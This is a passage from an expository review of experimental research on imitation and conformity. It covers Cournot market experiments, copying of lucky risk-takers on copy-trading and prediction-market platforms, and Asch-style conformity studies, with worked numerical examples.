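Average output was highest when participants saw their rivals and lowest when they saw their counterparts, as the theory predicts, and the differences were statistically significant. But the effect was much smaller than in the simulation. Picking letters at random would produce an average output of 29.8, and participants who saw their rivals went only about 40% of the way from that figure to the simulated 37.7. Their output was still rising, but averaged only 33.6 over the last 30 rounds.

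The perfect match in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Nash output of 30 is almost the same as the random average. Participants who watched their counterparts had not settled on 30, since their choices had an average variance of 54, compared with 57 for random choice and zero for someone who always produced 30. The experiment therefore shows that seeing rivals raises output, but not that seeing counterparts leads people to the Nash equilibrium.

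Individual choices give more direct evidence of copying. Between 48% and 59% of them fitted the rule "imitate the best", compared with 35% for simulated players that chose each letter as often as participants did, but regardless of payoffs. About a tenth of participants were nearly pure imitators, whose choices fitted the rule more than 80% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how much people copied. Participants repeated their previous choice in 35% to 48% of rounds, and repeating a choice that has just earned the most counts as imitating the best. The simulated players had no tendency to repeat themselves, so habit could account for part of the gap. Between 27% and 42% of choices were letters that the participant had neither used nor seen anyone else use in the previous round, which no rule based purely on copying can explain.

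Apesteguia and colleagues also found that participants who changed their choice were more likely to pick the most successful one they had seen if it had earned much more than their own. For someone who watched rivals and saw a top payoff of 800, the estimates imply a probability of about 14% if she was 100 points behind and 35% if she was 400 behind. For someone who watched counterparts, the probabilities are about 14% and 21%. The size of the gap had a clear effect, but the level of the top payoff did not. This supports Schlag's idea that people copy in proportion to the difference in payoff.

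Participants also copied rivals more than counterparts, which no existing theory predicted. Copying counterparts seems more sensible, because a rival might have had a different payoff rule. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that people are more tempted to copy a direct competitor's success, perhaps because copying protects them from falling behind rivals for the same resources.

Many participants knew that they were copying. When asked what had mattered to their decisions, 39 of the 54 who watched rivals mentioned the rivals' payoffs, and 34 mentioned their own past payoffs. In their own words, ten of the 54 described copying the others in their market, while nine said they had chosen at random. Another eight had figured out roughly how the payoffs worked. One of these eight had tried to get everyone to choose the lowest output, but complained that "my co-players like to play E".

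### Making the task harder

If copying is a shortcut for people who cannot work out the best choice, they should copy more when the best choice is harder to find. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003), in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, tested this with students in Barcelona, in 22-round markets with two or three firms. The experiment had three levels of difficulty, all with the same underlying market.

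In the easy version, participants had unlimited time and a table of profits for every combination of outputs. In the hard version, they had one minute per round and had to work out profits from long, awkward lists of prices and costs. In the hardest, they had no list of prices and knew only that the price depended on total output. In the two harder versions, the screen marked the most profitable firm with asterisks to make copying as easy as possible. The last two rounds paid ten times as much as the others.

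| Average output per firm in the last two rounds | Easy | Hard | Hardest | Nash equilibrium | Walrasian outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 18.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 20 | 30 |
| Three firms | 23.7 | 24.3 | 26.4 | 22 | 30 |

Output was higher in the harder versions, though the increase was statistically significant only in markets with two firms. Output stayed well below the Walrasian level and did not trend towards it. More copying does not seem to explain the increase. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend estimated how well several rules predicted whether a participant would raise, lower or keep their output. The weight on imitating the best did not differ significantly between versions, while the weight on the best response fell from about 0.35 in the easy version to 0.10 or less in the harder ones. Outputs also became more scattered. People who could no longer find the best response seem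 to have become confused instead of copying their most successful rival.

This is good evidence against the idea that difficulty makes people copy more. It is weaker evidence that people do not copy at all, although Bosch-Domènech and Vriend describe their participants as reluctant to copy. In their estimates, imitating the best has a larger weight than any other rule at every level of difficulty. Part of that weight may again come from successful firms that left their output unchanged.

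Bosch-Domènech and Vriend attribute the difference between their results and those of Huck and colleagues mostly to the range of outputs participants could choose. People who know little about a market tend to start near the middle of the range. In the experiment by Huck and colleagues, the middle was 50 units per firm, about twice the Walrasian output, so everyone began with heavy losses. As they cut back, their losses first stopped at the Walrasian output. In Barcelona, participants could choose only from 8 to 32 units, so the middle was 20, close to the Nash equilibrium. They earned good profits from the start and could see those profits shrink when output rose.

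When the upper limit on output is only slightly above the Walrasian level, firms' random experiments mostly fall below that level and pull the average down. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend simulated imitators under 3,600 combinations of assumptions. A higher limit raised average output in every case, and more firms brought output closer to the Walrasian level. The number of rounds made little difference in most cases. In the Bonn experiment, the highest output allowed was the Walrasian level, which helps explain why its average stayed so far below 40.

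Bosch-Domènech and Vriend also note that firms can reach the Walrasian outcome without copying if people want to beat their rivals. In a two-firm market, a firm that produces its share of the Walrasian output never earns less than its rival. In an extra session of the easy two-firm version, the experimenters paid only the more profitable firm in each round, and all 18 participants produced exactly 30 in the last two rounds. Showing people their rivals' profits could therefore raise output by making them more competitive, as well as by giving them something to copy.

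### An unequal start

Vega-Redondo's theorem no longer holds if one firm has even a small fixed cost advantage. Apesteguia and colleagues tested whether behaviour changes too. At University College London, 45 participants played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds, choosing from 40 possible outputs between 20 and 40. In eight groups, one firm received a bonus of 50 points each round, which the participants did not know about. In the other seven, all firms were equal.

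The bonus raised profits in the simulations but made no significant difference in the laboratory. Output averaged 34.7 with the bonus and 34.1 without it, and the most common choice in both conditions was 40, the Walrasian output. Profits excluding the bonus were about 40% below the Nash level in both conditions.

Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that the link between information about rivals and intense competition is more robust than the theorem. The result also suggests that people do not follow "imitate the best" exactly, since the simulated firms did and became less competitive. One possible reason is that participants in Bonn were much less likely to copy when the payoff gap was small. If participants in London behaved the same way, few would have copied a firm that was ahead by 50 points or less, a small gap when each firm could earn 900 in the Nash equilibrium. With only 15 groups,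 the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

### Twelve hundred rounds

All these experiments lasted between 22 and 60 rounds, which researchers considered long enough for behaviour to settle. Friedman and colleagues ran 1,200 rounds by making each one last only four seconds. Participants saw everyone's latest output and profit on a graph and could change their output with one click, or do nothing and keep it. The 72 participants, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, knew that all firms had the same payoff rule but not what it was. They played in markets of two or three firms and met new rivals after every 400 rounds.

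| Median output per firm | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| Walrasian outcome | 6 | 4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Highest joint profit | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the first 50 rounds, the markets were as competitive as in earlier experiments. Output then began to fall, eventually dropping below the Nash equilibrium. By the last 400 rounds, the median profit in two-firm markets was 68.5, just short of the collusive maximum of 69 and almost three times the median of the first 50 rounds. Mean output was still 1.34, so not every pair colluded. Three-firm markets changed more slowly and differed more from each other, but their median output also ended below the Nash level.

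### What replaced imitation

Friedman and colleagues estimated which rules participants followed at each stage. In the first 50 rounds, participants in two-firm markets closed about 59% of the gap to the highest output in their market, which normally belonged to the most profitable firm. In the last 50 rounds, this figure fell to 10% and was no longer statistically significant. Participants instead moved about a third of the way towards their rival's output, whether or not the rival had earned more. In three-firm markets, the weight on the highest output fell from 0.66 to zero, while the weight on the rivals' average output rose from about zero to 0.56.

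The new behaviour combined this matching with a second rule, called "win-continue, lose-reverse". A firm that has just changed its output moves it further in the same direction if its profit rose, and in the opposite direction if its profit fell. Participants already did this to some extent in the early rounds, so only the matching was new. Together, the rules can lead firms all the way to collusion even though neither involves a plan to collude.

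Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is 120 minus their total output. Each produces 60 in the Walrasian outcome and 40 in the Nash equilibrium, and their joint profit is highest when each produces 30. They start at 50 each and earn 1,000 each. If both cut their output to 49, each earns 1,078, so both keep cutting. At 40 each they earn 1,600, and a firm that moved to 39 alone would earn 1,599 and turn back. But if both move to 39, each earns 1,638, so they continue past the Nash equilibrium until they reach 30, where each earns 1,800. Cutting to 29 would lower each firm's profit to 1,798, so they would turn back.

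Two firms that both follow win-continue, lose-reverse end up changing output in the same direction, even if they start in opposite directions. Suppose one raises output from 50 to 51 and the other cuts it from 50 to 49. Total output is unchanged, so the price stays at 20, and the first firm's profit rises to 1,020 while the second's falls to 980. The first therefore continues to 52 and the second goes back to 50. Total output is now higher and both profits fall, so both firms reverse. From then on they cut output together. This depends on both firms moving at the same time. If they take turns, each sees only how its own change affected its profit, and they end up at the Nash equilibrium.

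Matching then makes cheating unprofitable. If one firm raises its output from 30 to 45, it earns 2,025 for one round, a gain of 225. Its rival then matches it, and each earns 1,350 in every round until they cut back. When the first firm returns to 30, its rival soon does too. Friedman and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Markets that left collusion nearly always went through a spell of low profits for everyone before returning to it. In two-firm markets, the average spell of collusion lengthened from 24 rounds in the first block to 174 in the last, and the average time away from collusion after a firm cheated fell from 68 rounds to 14.

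Participants reached this outcome without learning the best response. At the end of some sessions, the experimenters paid them for correct answers to questions about which of two outputs would earn more in a single round. All 12 people asked about two-firm markets knew that they would earn more by cheating on a collusive rival, but none knew that they would earn more by matching a rival's Nash output than by exceeding it. Participants were not just following habits either, since collusion usually collapsed in the last few rounds of a block, when rivals had little time left to retaliate.

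The win-continue, lose-reverse rule also shows why a rule that fits individual choices well may not predict where a market will end up. Huck and colleagues had tested it in their four-firm markets under the name "trial and error". About 80% of choices fitted a weak version of the rule, which requires only that people do not move in the wrong direction. In their simulations, firms that followed the rule came close to collusion, but none of the real markets colluded. They point out that the prediction holds only if every firm follows the rule, and that one firm behaving differently can lead to a very different outcome.

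### What longer experience changes

Fifty rounds took about three minutes in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues and over an hour in earlier ones, but people behaved much the same over those rounds. The amount of experience therefore seems to matter more than time to think. Experiments of about 50 rounds stop near the point where competition is most intense, and their results describe how people start out in an unfamiliar market, not how they behave once they know it well.

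The change also depends on the number of firms. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion – A Comment*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with a straight-line demand curve and the same rivals for all 1,200 rounds, which should have made collusion easier. Three of their six two-firm markets colluded, and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. None of the six four-firm markets colluded for long. Their output fell for about 600 rounds and then levelled off, averaging 22.2 per firm over the last 400 rounds, between the Nash output of 19.8 and the Walrasian 24.75. Three of these markets stayed close to the Walrasian outcome throughout. Shorter experiments had already found more collusion with two firms than with four, according to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*.

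How closely 1,200 rounds resemble a real market depends on how often firms make decisions. A company that chooses its capacity once a year may never get past the equivalent of the first 50 rounds. A seller who adjusts supply every day makes 1,200 decisions within about four years. Real market conditions also change, whereas the payoff rule in these experiments stayed the same.

The length of an experiment also matters for competition policy. Regulators have worried that firms collude more easily when they can see what each rival is doing, and the European Commission has often let trade associations publish only industry totals. However, in the short experiments reported in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) found that firms competed harder when they saw each rival's actions and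 profits than when they saw only averages. The long experiments leave the question open, because two-firm markets with full information about rivals often ended in collusion, but nobody ran the same 1,200 rounds with only industry averages for comparison.

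## Copying other people's successful gambles

Unlike firms in a market, many people who copy success do not affect each other's payoffs. Copying can still mislead them when results depend partly on luck, because the highest earners are then mostly people who took large risks and won. Anyone who copies them takes on similar risks but cannot count on the same luck.

### How luck selects risk-takers

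Suppose 100 people choose between a safe option that pays 5 and a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 on average. Half of the people choose each option, and about 15 of the 50 gamblers win, making them the top earners. If everyone sees all the results and imitates the top earners, all 100 people gamble in the next round, and the average payoff falls from 4.3 to 3.6.

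The effect depends on how many people each person sees. In a large population that starts evenly split, the share who gamble falls to 40% after one round if each person sees one other, because a gambler beats a safe player only 30% of the time. Diners who followed the rule "imitate if better" moved to the steadier restaurant for the same reason. But the share rises to 56% if each person sees four others, 80% with nine and 96% with nineteen. The more results people see, the more likely they are to see a winner, so a public ranking of thousands of traders encourages risk-taking much more than a chat with a neighbour.

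People could avoid the mistake by comparing averages, but they would need to see the losers as well as the winners. With 50 gamblers, the gamble averages more than 5 only if at least 21 win, which happens about 5% of the time.

More risk is not always worse. If the prize were 20, the gamble would pay 6 on average, so copying the winners would raise the average payoff. Some people would still reasonably prefer a certain 5.

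### Looking up lucky predecessors

Offerman and Schotter (2009), in *Imitation and luck*, tested whether people copy others whose gambles succeeded by luck. Participants made a risky decision in which luck affected each person's result separately. Before choosing, they could look up earlier participants who had faced the same problem, ranked by success. One task was a production decision. According to the 2007 working paper of the same title, participants could have searched the earlier records for information that would help them solve the problem rationally, but they mostly looked up and imitated lucky risk-takers.

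The other task was a takeover game. In the standard version, a company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 1.5 times as much to a buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and he accepts any bid that at least matches it. If a buyer bids 60, the owner sells only when the company is worth 60 or less to him. On average, it is then worth 30 to him and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. The best bid is therefore zero, and bidding more is a mistake called the winner's curse. Yet a buyer who bids 60 for a company worth exactly 60 to its owner gains 30, while a buyer who bids 20 can gain at most 10. High bidders therefore take the top places when buyers are ranked by their gains.

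In another version of the game, people tend to bid too little, which is called the loser's curse. If the company is worth between 50 and 100 to its owner, for example, the best bid is 100, but a buyer who overlooks what the owner's acceptance reveals would bid only about 81. Offerman and Schotter's participants tended to imitate successful bidders in both versions, although doing so was not optimal in any of the tasks. This imitation made the winner's curse worse and the loser's curse milder.

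Participants who could look up others also appeared more risk-seeking than those who could not. A researcher who saw only their choices might conclude that they liked risk, when they were copying people who had won. *When Imitating Successful Others Fails* (Van Tilburg and Mahadevan, 2019) similarly reports that people who succeed by accident inspire risky decisions and can hurt the performance of those who follow them.

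### Rankings and a copy button

Copy-trading platforms such as eToro rank investors by their results and let users copy one automatically. When the chosen investor puts 1% of their portfolio into an asset, the copier's account does the same. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2020) reproduced the main features of these platforms in a laboratory in Heidelberg.

The 176 participants chose one of four assets and then decided when to sell it, within 40 periods. Every asset started at 100. Asset A stayed there, while B rose by 5% or fell by 4% each period with equal probability. C and D could rise faster but might crash to 50 and stay there. D, the riskiest, had a 4% chance of crashing in each period. If held to the end, it crashed about 80% of the time. Its average final value was 118, less than B's 122, so it suited only people who enjoy risk. In an earlier choice between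 lotteries, just three participants had shown a preference for risk. Everyone could simulate the risky assets' prices as often as they liked.

Participants then faced the same decision again. Some received no new information. Others first saw a ranked list of the assets and profits of 80 earlier participants. A third group saw the list and could also copy someone on it, without knowing what that person had done the second time.

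| Before the second decision | Participants | Chose D in the second decision |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 80 | 32.5% |
| Ranked list | 48 | 48% |
| Ranked list and copy button | 48 | 65%, including those who copied someone who had chosen D |

In the last group, 17 people (35%) copied someone. Twelve of them copied the top earner, and 15 copied someone who had picked D. The ranking also affected people who made their own decisions. Those who saw the ranking and chose D sold in about period 21 on average, compared with period 11 for those who chose D without seeing the ranking. This delay raises the chance of a crash from 36% to 58%. Participants who were more risk-averse were more likely to copy, although this result weakened when Apesteguia and colleagues controlled for other characteristics.

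The table probably overstates the effect of the ranking. In the first decision, before anyone had seen a list, 27% of the people in the two ranking groups chose D, compared with 15% of those who never saw one. That gap of 12 percentage points is half the later gap of 24. The evidence that the copy button adds to the effect of the ranking is also weak. With 48 people per group, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 48% and 65% about one time in ten.

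The group with the copy button had the highest average earnings, because most copiers followed the top earner, who switched to the safer asset B and did well. Apesteguia and colleagues reasonably judge the decisions by the risks people accepted rather than by the results.

Seeing other people's results does not always increase risk-taking. In an experiment by Baghestanian and colleagues (2016), cited by Apesteguia and colleagues, traders who observed others held less risky portfolios, possibly because they also learned about outcomes that had not occurred. If people see only others' choices and not the results, luck cannot determine whom they copy. *I Did it Your Way* (Delfino, Marengo and Ploner, 2013) reports an experiment in Trento in which participants saw how much others had invested in a gamble but not what they had earned. Participants adjusted their investments towards the amounts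 they saw, and those who learned they had been less cautious than their peers adjusted more.

### Real copy-trading platforms

*When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven months of trading on eToro in 2013 by 164,634 people, 73% of whom copied others. The copiers' average loss was 0.61% on copied trades and 0.07% on trades they chose themselves. Both figures come from the same people, so a difference in ability between copiers and non-copiers cannot explain the gap.

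However, these losses are not direct evidence of the winner-copying mechanism. Joseph and colleagues estimated that popularity influenced whom people copied far more than recent returns did, and the two were barely related. They also found that past returns did not predict future returns, so copying recent winners would not have been reliable either. Copiers who often changed whom they followed did better than those who rarely switched.

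A good record can also hide large risks. Apesteguia and colleagues report that in an earlier study of eToro by Liu and colleagues (2014), copied trades were more likely than ordinary trades to make a profit, but their gains were smaller and their losses typically larger. A trader who takes small profits and holds on to losing positions can make money on most trades and still have a single loss wipe out the gains.

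Followers may get little warning of such a loss. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, tracked 10,395 accounts on Hyperliquid, an exchange with public trading records. All had once held at least $25,000, Peng's minimum for an account worth copying. Within about 11 months, a quarter of them lost more than 70% of their peak value through trading and did not soon recover, not counting losses on days when the whole market crashed. Peng found no gradual change in behaviour before 69% of the 2,477 collapses examined, and riskier behaviour came before the losses in only 9%. Some of these traders had presumably been reckless all along but not yet unlucky. The study shows how dangerous it is to copy traders on this exchange, but not whether the top earners are the most dangerous to copy, because it did not compare highly ranked accounts with others.

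### When winners have skill

In the example of the 100 people, the winners knew no more than the losers. But if some people are better at choosing, success is evidence of skill, and copying winners can be sensible. A farmer whose harvest is larger than the neighbours' every year probably knows something they don't. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people have skill, how large their advantage is and how many results the imitator can see.

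Suppose 30 traders out of 1,000 have a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet and the other 970 have a 50% chance. After 20 bets each, about 4 skilled traders and 20 unskilled ones will have won at least 15. Someone who copies one of these 24 has only a one-in-six chance of following a skilled trader. After 200 bets, about 16 skilled traders and 3 unskilled ones will have won at least 120, and someone who copies one of them has about an 85% chance of following a skilled trader.

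The table shows roughly how many independent even-money bets it takes to detect skill 80% of the time. The middle column allows a 5% chance of mistaking an unskilled trader for a skilled one. The last column allows a 5% chance of making that mistake at least once among 1,000 traders, which is the relevant standard when choosing from a ranking.

| True win rate | Bets needed to test one trader | Bets needed per trader when searching among 1,000 |
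|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 560 |
| 55% | 620 | 2,240 |
| 52% | 3,860 | 14,000 |

Investment returns can take even longer to judge. If a fund manager beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and that yearly margin has a standard deviation of 10 points, meeting the standard in the middle column requires about 155 years of results.

Win rates are also misleading when bets have different odds. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, someone who only buys shares at 90 cents should win about 90% of the time without any skill. A test of skill therefore has to compare the number of wins with the number implied by the prices. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) uses such a test alongside a screening rule that requires, among other things, at least 20 events in 180 days and a win rate of 65%. An unskilled trader who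 made 20 even-money bets would reach that win rate 13% of the time. Jia and Sun acknowledge that passing the screen does not establish skill.

Bets on related events provide less evidence of skill than the same number of independent bets. Ten bets on the same candidate in ten states may all win for one reason. In Jia and Sun's simulations, between 12.5% and 39.4% of apparent discoveries of skill were false when the test did not account for such connections, compared with at most 0.6% when it did.

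Another way to test for skill is to randomly reverse the direction of a trader's bets many times and check whether the real profit is unusually high by comparison. Gomez-Cram and colleagues applied this test to Polymarket. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*, they classified 3.14% of 1.7 million accounts as skilled winners, but only 12% of the most profitable accounts qualified. About 60% of the lucky winners later began to lose money. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that 44% of the accounts that looked skilled on one set of events also did so on another, compared with about 10% for mutual-fund managers. This is strong evidence that some traders have skill. But the researchers chose the second set of events at random, not from a later period, so the figure does not show how long an advantage lasts.

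Evidence on whether traders' success persists is mixed. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) ranked traders by how prices moved after their orders. Among traders with at least 100 orders in each of two successive ten-day periods, the rankings in the two periods had a correlation of 0.52. Jia and Sun studied 1,101 promising Polymarket accounts and found that the odds of a profitable week were 2.63 times higher after a profitable week, but the pattern weakened when they excluded weeks with no profit or loss. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, found modest persistence from month to month but warned that it may reflect which traders remain in the sample.

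### Copying a skilled trader

Someone who copies a skilled trader may not earn the same return, because the copier buys later. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, prove that copiers always earn less in markets where each purchase automatically raises the price, even if they copy immediately. On Polymarket, other sellers may arrive between the two purchases, so the copier's price need not be worse. But Akey and colleagues found that successful traders there tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders accept existing offers, as a copier in a hurry must also do.

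Jia and Sun tried copying with real money in October 2026. Their program made 20 purchases of about $1 each, usually within a few minutes of the original trade, and paid a higher price than the original trader in 13 of them. It lost $3.04 in total. A larger simulation with 283 purchases made $44.18, but it would have lost $11.89 without the $56.07 it earned from a single bet on the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

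## Following others when their choices carry no information

People also follow others even when they can learn nothing useful from those people's choices and results. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, which changes what a person believes, from normative influence, which comes from the wish to fit in or avoid disapproval. The two usually occur together, so researchers have tried to design situations where only one can operate.

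### Asch's line experiments

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955) described his best-known experiment. Seven to nine male students compared a line on one card with three lines on another, and each said aloud which of the three matched it. Only one of them was a real participant, and he heard nearly all the others answer before his turn. Asch had told the others to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 trials. They put no open pressure on the participant. Asch (1956) reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* that they were instructed to speak clearly, not to look directly at him and not to feign surprise at his answers.

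People who judged the lines on their own were right more than 99% of the time. The 123 participants who faced a unanimous majority gave its wrong answer in 36.8% of the critical trials. About a quarter never did so, while some did so nearly every time. The British Psychological Society points out that 95% of participants defied the majority at least once, which textbooks tend to stress less than the yielding.

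Asch then varied the opposition.

| Who disagreed with the participant | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One person | Almost none |
| Two people | 13.6% |
| Three people | 31.8% |
| The whole group | 36.8% |
| The whole group except one person, who answered correctly | About 9% |
| The whole group, but one person chose a line even further from the right length | 9% |

Participants who could see the right answer still had reason to doubt it, because agreement among several people with good eyesight is strong evidence. Yielding was therefore not necessarily pure conformity. Suppose everyone judges lines correctly 99% of the time, errs independently and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick either of the other two lines. If two people agree on one line and the participant sees another, Bayes' rule gives odds of 198 to 1 that the two are right rather than the participant. Someone who reasoned this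 way would yield far more often than Asch's participants did. Some participants evidently did reason this way, since one group of those who yielded most had quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right."

Other details fit this account less well. Many participants who went along with the majority suspected that the others were just following the first speaker. If so, the majority's answers were no better evidence than one person's, and a single opponent swayed hardly anyone. Some said they had yielded in order "not to spoil your results", and others wanted to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. Even when the lines differed by seven inches, a few participants gave the majority's answer.

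The last row of the table is also hard to explain by information alone. A dissenter who picks an even worse line gives the participant no reason to trust his own eyes, yet errors fell about as far as they did with an ally who answered correctly. Having someone else disagree with the majority apparently helped in itself, although the dissenter may also have shown that people in the room could get the lines wrong. But when an ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, participants yielded about as often as if they had never had an ally. They yielded less if the ally instead left the room for an appointment.

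### Paying for correct answers

Asch's participants lost no money by being wrong. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 people, each placed among five confederates. The confederates answered six of the ten comparisons wrongly. Every participant received 20 Swiss francs, and about half also earned one franc for each correct answer.

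Participants without the extra payment gave the wrong answer in 33% of the critical trials, close to Asch's figure. With the payment, the rate fell to 25%. The average number of errors fell from 1.97 to 1.47 out of six, which was statistically significant, although only two of the six trials showed a significant difference individually. Participants offered the payment therefore gave up about one and a half francs on average, a small price for avoiding a public disagreement. Larger rewards might have reduced the errors further.

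Paying people for correct answers should affect the two kinds of influence differently. It should reduce normative yielding, because agreeing with a group that is wrong now loses them money. But it also gives people who are unsure more reason to consult a group that may know better. This could explain why the earlier studies that Franzen and Mader review seem to conflict. Baron and colleagues (1996) found that a reward roughly halved yielding in an easy eyewitness task and increased it in a hard one. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) found that paying for correct answers to trivia questions led people to choose the most popular answer more often. Franzen and Mader think their result casts doubt on these findings, but they used lines that most people can judge by eye, whereas the popular answer to a trivia question is often a useful clue.

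The Bern participants also answered five questions about politics aloud, after hearing the confederates. When the group wanted more power for trade unions, 72% of participants supported it, compared with 29% when the group opposed it. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. These questions have no correct answers, and the participants may rarely have thought about them, so the group could have persuaded them, or they could have said something they did not believe.

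### Two models of conformity

Economists have modelled the wish to fit in in two main ways. The simpler is to subtract a penalty for departing from what others do. Suppose that colleagues dine together and each pays for their own meal. If *x* is what a diner spends, *t* is what she would spend if she ate alone and *m* is the group's average, her utility could be

*U* = −(*x* − *t*)² − *k*(*x* − *m*)²,

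where *k* measures how much she minds being different. Her best choice is then

*x* = (*t* + *km*) / (1 + *k*).

If she would rather spend *t* = 20 and the average is *m* = 30, she spends 20 when *k* = 0, 22 when *k* = 0.25 and 25 when *k* = 1. When *k* = 1, a colleague who would rather spend 40 spends 35. Both move towards the average but neither reaches it, so you can still tell from their bills who is thrifty.

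In the other approach, people care about what their choices reveal. Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, assumes that people value their own consumption and their status, which depends on what others believe about their tastes. Others can't see these tastes directly, so they infer them from actions.

A simplified example shows how this can lead people with different tastes to make the same choice. The restaurant has a cheap, a medium and an expensive dish. Half of the colleagues like the medium dish best, a quarter are thrifty and prefer the cheap one, and a quarter are extravagant and prefer the expensive one. Moving one step away from a favourite dish reduces a diner's enjoyment by 3 points. The group admires moderate tastes, so a diner gains status worth *S* times the probability the others assign to her being moderate.

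If *S* = 2, a thrifty diner orders the cheap dish, because even if ordering the medium dish convinced everyone that she was moderate, she would gain 2 points and lose 3. Now suppose that *S* = 10 and everyone else orders the medium dish. Her colleagues learn nothing from her ordering it too, so they still think she is moderate with probability ½, which is worth 5 points to her. After losing 3 points of enjoyment, she is 2 points better off than if she had ordered the cheap dish and revealed herself as thrifty. The extravagant diners reason in the same way, so all three types order the same meal, which economists call pooling.

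In this example, nobody gives up their favourite dish if *S* is below 3, and everyone can settle on the medium dish if *S* is above 6. In between, some people conform. With *S* = 4, a third of the thrifty and extravagant diners order the medium dish in equilibrium. In Bernheim's general model, too, nobody conforms when status matters little, but when it matters enough, many people follow a rigid standard despite their different tastes.

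Exact agreement does not prove that people are protecting their status. If the penalty in the first model were proportional to the distance from the average, rather than to its square, people whose tastes were close to the average would also choose exactly the average. A better test is to let people order in private. A diner who cares only about status would then choose the cheap dish, but one who dislikes being different for its own sake would still spend more than 20.

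When people make the same choice whatever their tastes, they also hide those tastes from each other, so a group can keep up a habit that few of its members enjoy. *Conformity Concerns* describes research showing that many people overestimate how much their peers like alcohol. It cites a 1998 experiment by Schroeder and Prentice in which undergraduates who learned their peers' actual preferences drank 40% less than those who heard only about the health risks.

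### Choosing to watch people who know nothing

*Conformity in the lab* (Goeree and Yariv, 2015) reports experiments in which participants made decisions in sequence, much as in the cascade experiments, but first chose whether to see an informative private signal or the choices of earlier participants. Those earlier participants had not taken a signal themselves, so their choices carried no information about the right answer.

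Participants preferred to see the choices of people who knew nothing, rather than a useful signal, 34% of the time, and 88% of those who did so then followed those choices. Participants therefore copied uninformed people in about 30% of all decisions.

In another treatment, everyone's payment depended on the option the group's majority chose. Goeree and Yariv report that participants then looked at the uninformative choices 51% of the time, but only 59% of those who looked followed the majority, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The share of all decisions that copied the uninformed was again about 30%. When the experimenters multiplied the stakes by five, participants still chose to see the uninformative choices nearly half the time in both treatments, so indifference to small sums is unlikely to explain why they looked.

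Crosetto and Filippin (2017) take these results as evidence that people prefer to conform. But if that preference were strong and widespread, participants in ordinary cascade experiments should have copied too much, and on average they copied too little. Perhaps only a minority like to follow others. Participants in the cascade experiments may also have felt obliged to use the signal the experimenter gave them, whereas here they could decline it.

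### A peer's choice and a peer's luck

A person might copy someone else's gamble because she would hate to earn less than him. Lahno and Serra-Garcia (2015), in *Peer effects in risk taking*, separated this motive from the influence of the choice itself. In each of 18 problems, their 188 participants in Munich chose between a lottery that paid 20 euros or nothing and a safer one. They first decided alone, then faced the same problems in anonymous pairs. Everyone knew all the prizes and probabilities.

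One member of each pair was the peer. In the Choice treatment, the peer chose a lottery. In the Random treatment, the computer assigned her one. In the Coin treatment, she only rolled a simulated die unrelated to the lotteries. The other member, the decision maker, stated what he would choose in each of the two possible cases.

| Share of decisions | Coin | Random | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker departed from his earlier choice in at least one case | 17% | 18% | 33% |
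| Took the same lottery as the peer in both cases | 3.6% | 8.9% | 19.6% |
| Took the opposite lottery in both cases | 3.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

In the Coin treatment, "the same lottery" is an arbitrary label, so its 3.6% shows how often this pattern occurs without any social reason.

A single draw determined both members' payoffs, so copying the peer's lottery guaranteed equal earnings. Suppose the peer holds an even chance of 20 euros and the decision maker can take a certain 10. If he takes it, he ends up 10 ahead half the time and 10 behind half the time. If falling behind hurts him twice as much as being ahead pleases him, the comparison is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 to him, and he copies her unless he prefers the certain 10 by more than 5. The payoffs were the same whether the peer had chosen her lottery (Choice) or not (Random), so a fixed dislike of falling behind should produce as much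 copying in both conditions.

Copying was about twice as common in Choice as in Random. The evidence is suggestive, since each treatment had only 30 decision makers and the difference was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.06). Lahno and Serra-Garcia also found that copying of the risky and the safe lottery rose by similar amounts, 11 and 12 percentage points. This is more consistent with a fixed benefit from matching than with resentment that depends on how much risk the peer took. When they estimated the two motives in separate models, the benefit from matching was larger in Choice than in Random, while the dislike of falling behind did not change significantly.

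The peer knew nothing about the lotteries that the decision maker didn't know. But people may be unsure which of two lotteries they prefer, and another person's choice can reassure them that an option is sensible. Lahno and Serra-Garcia draw on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people judge whether their opinions are correct by comparing them with other people's. People still have this reason to consider a peer's choice when it reveals nothing about the prizes.

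### Wanting an asset and owning it
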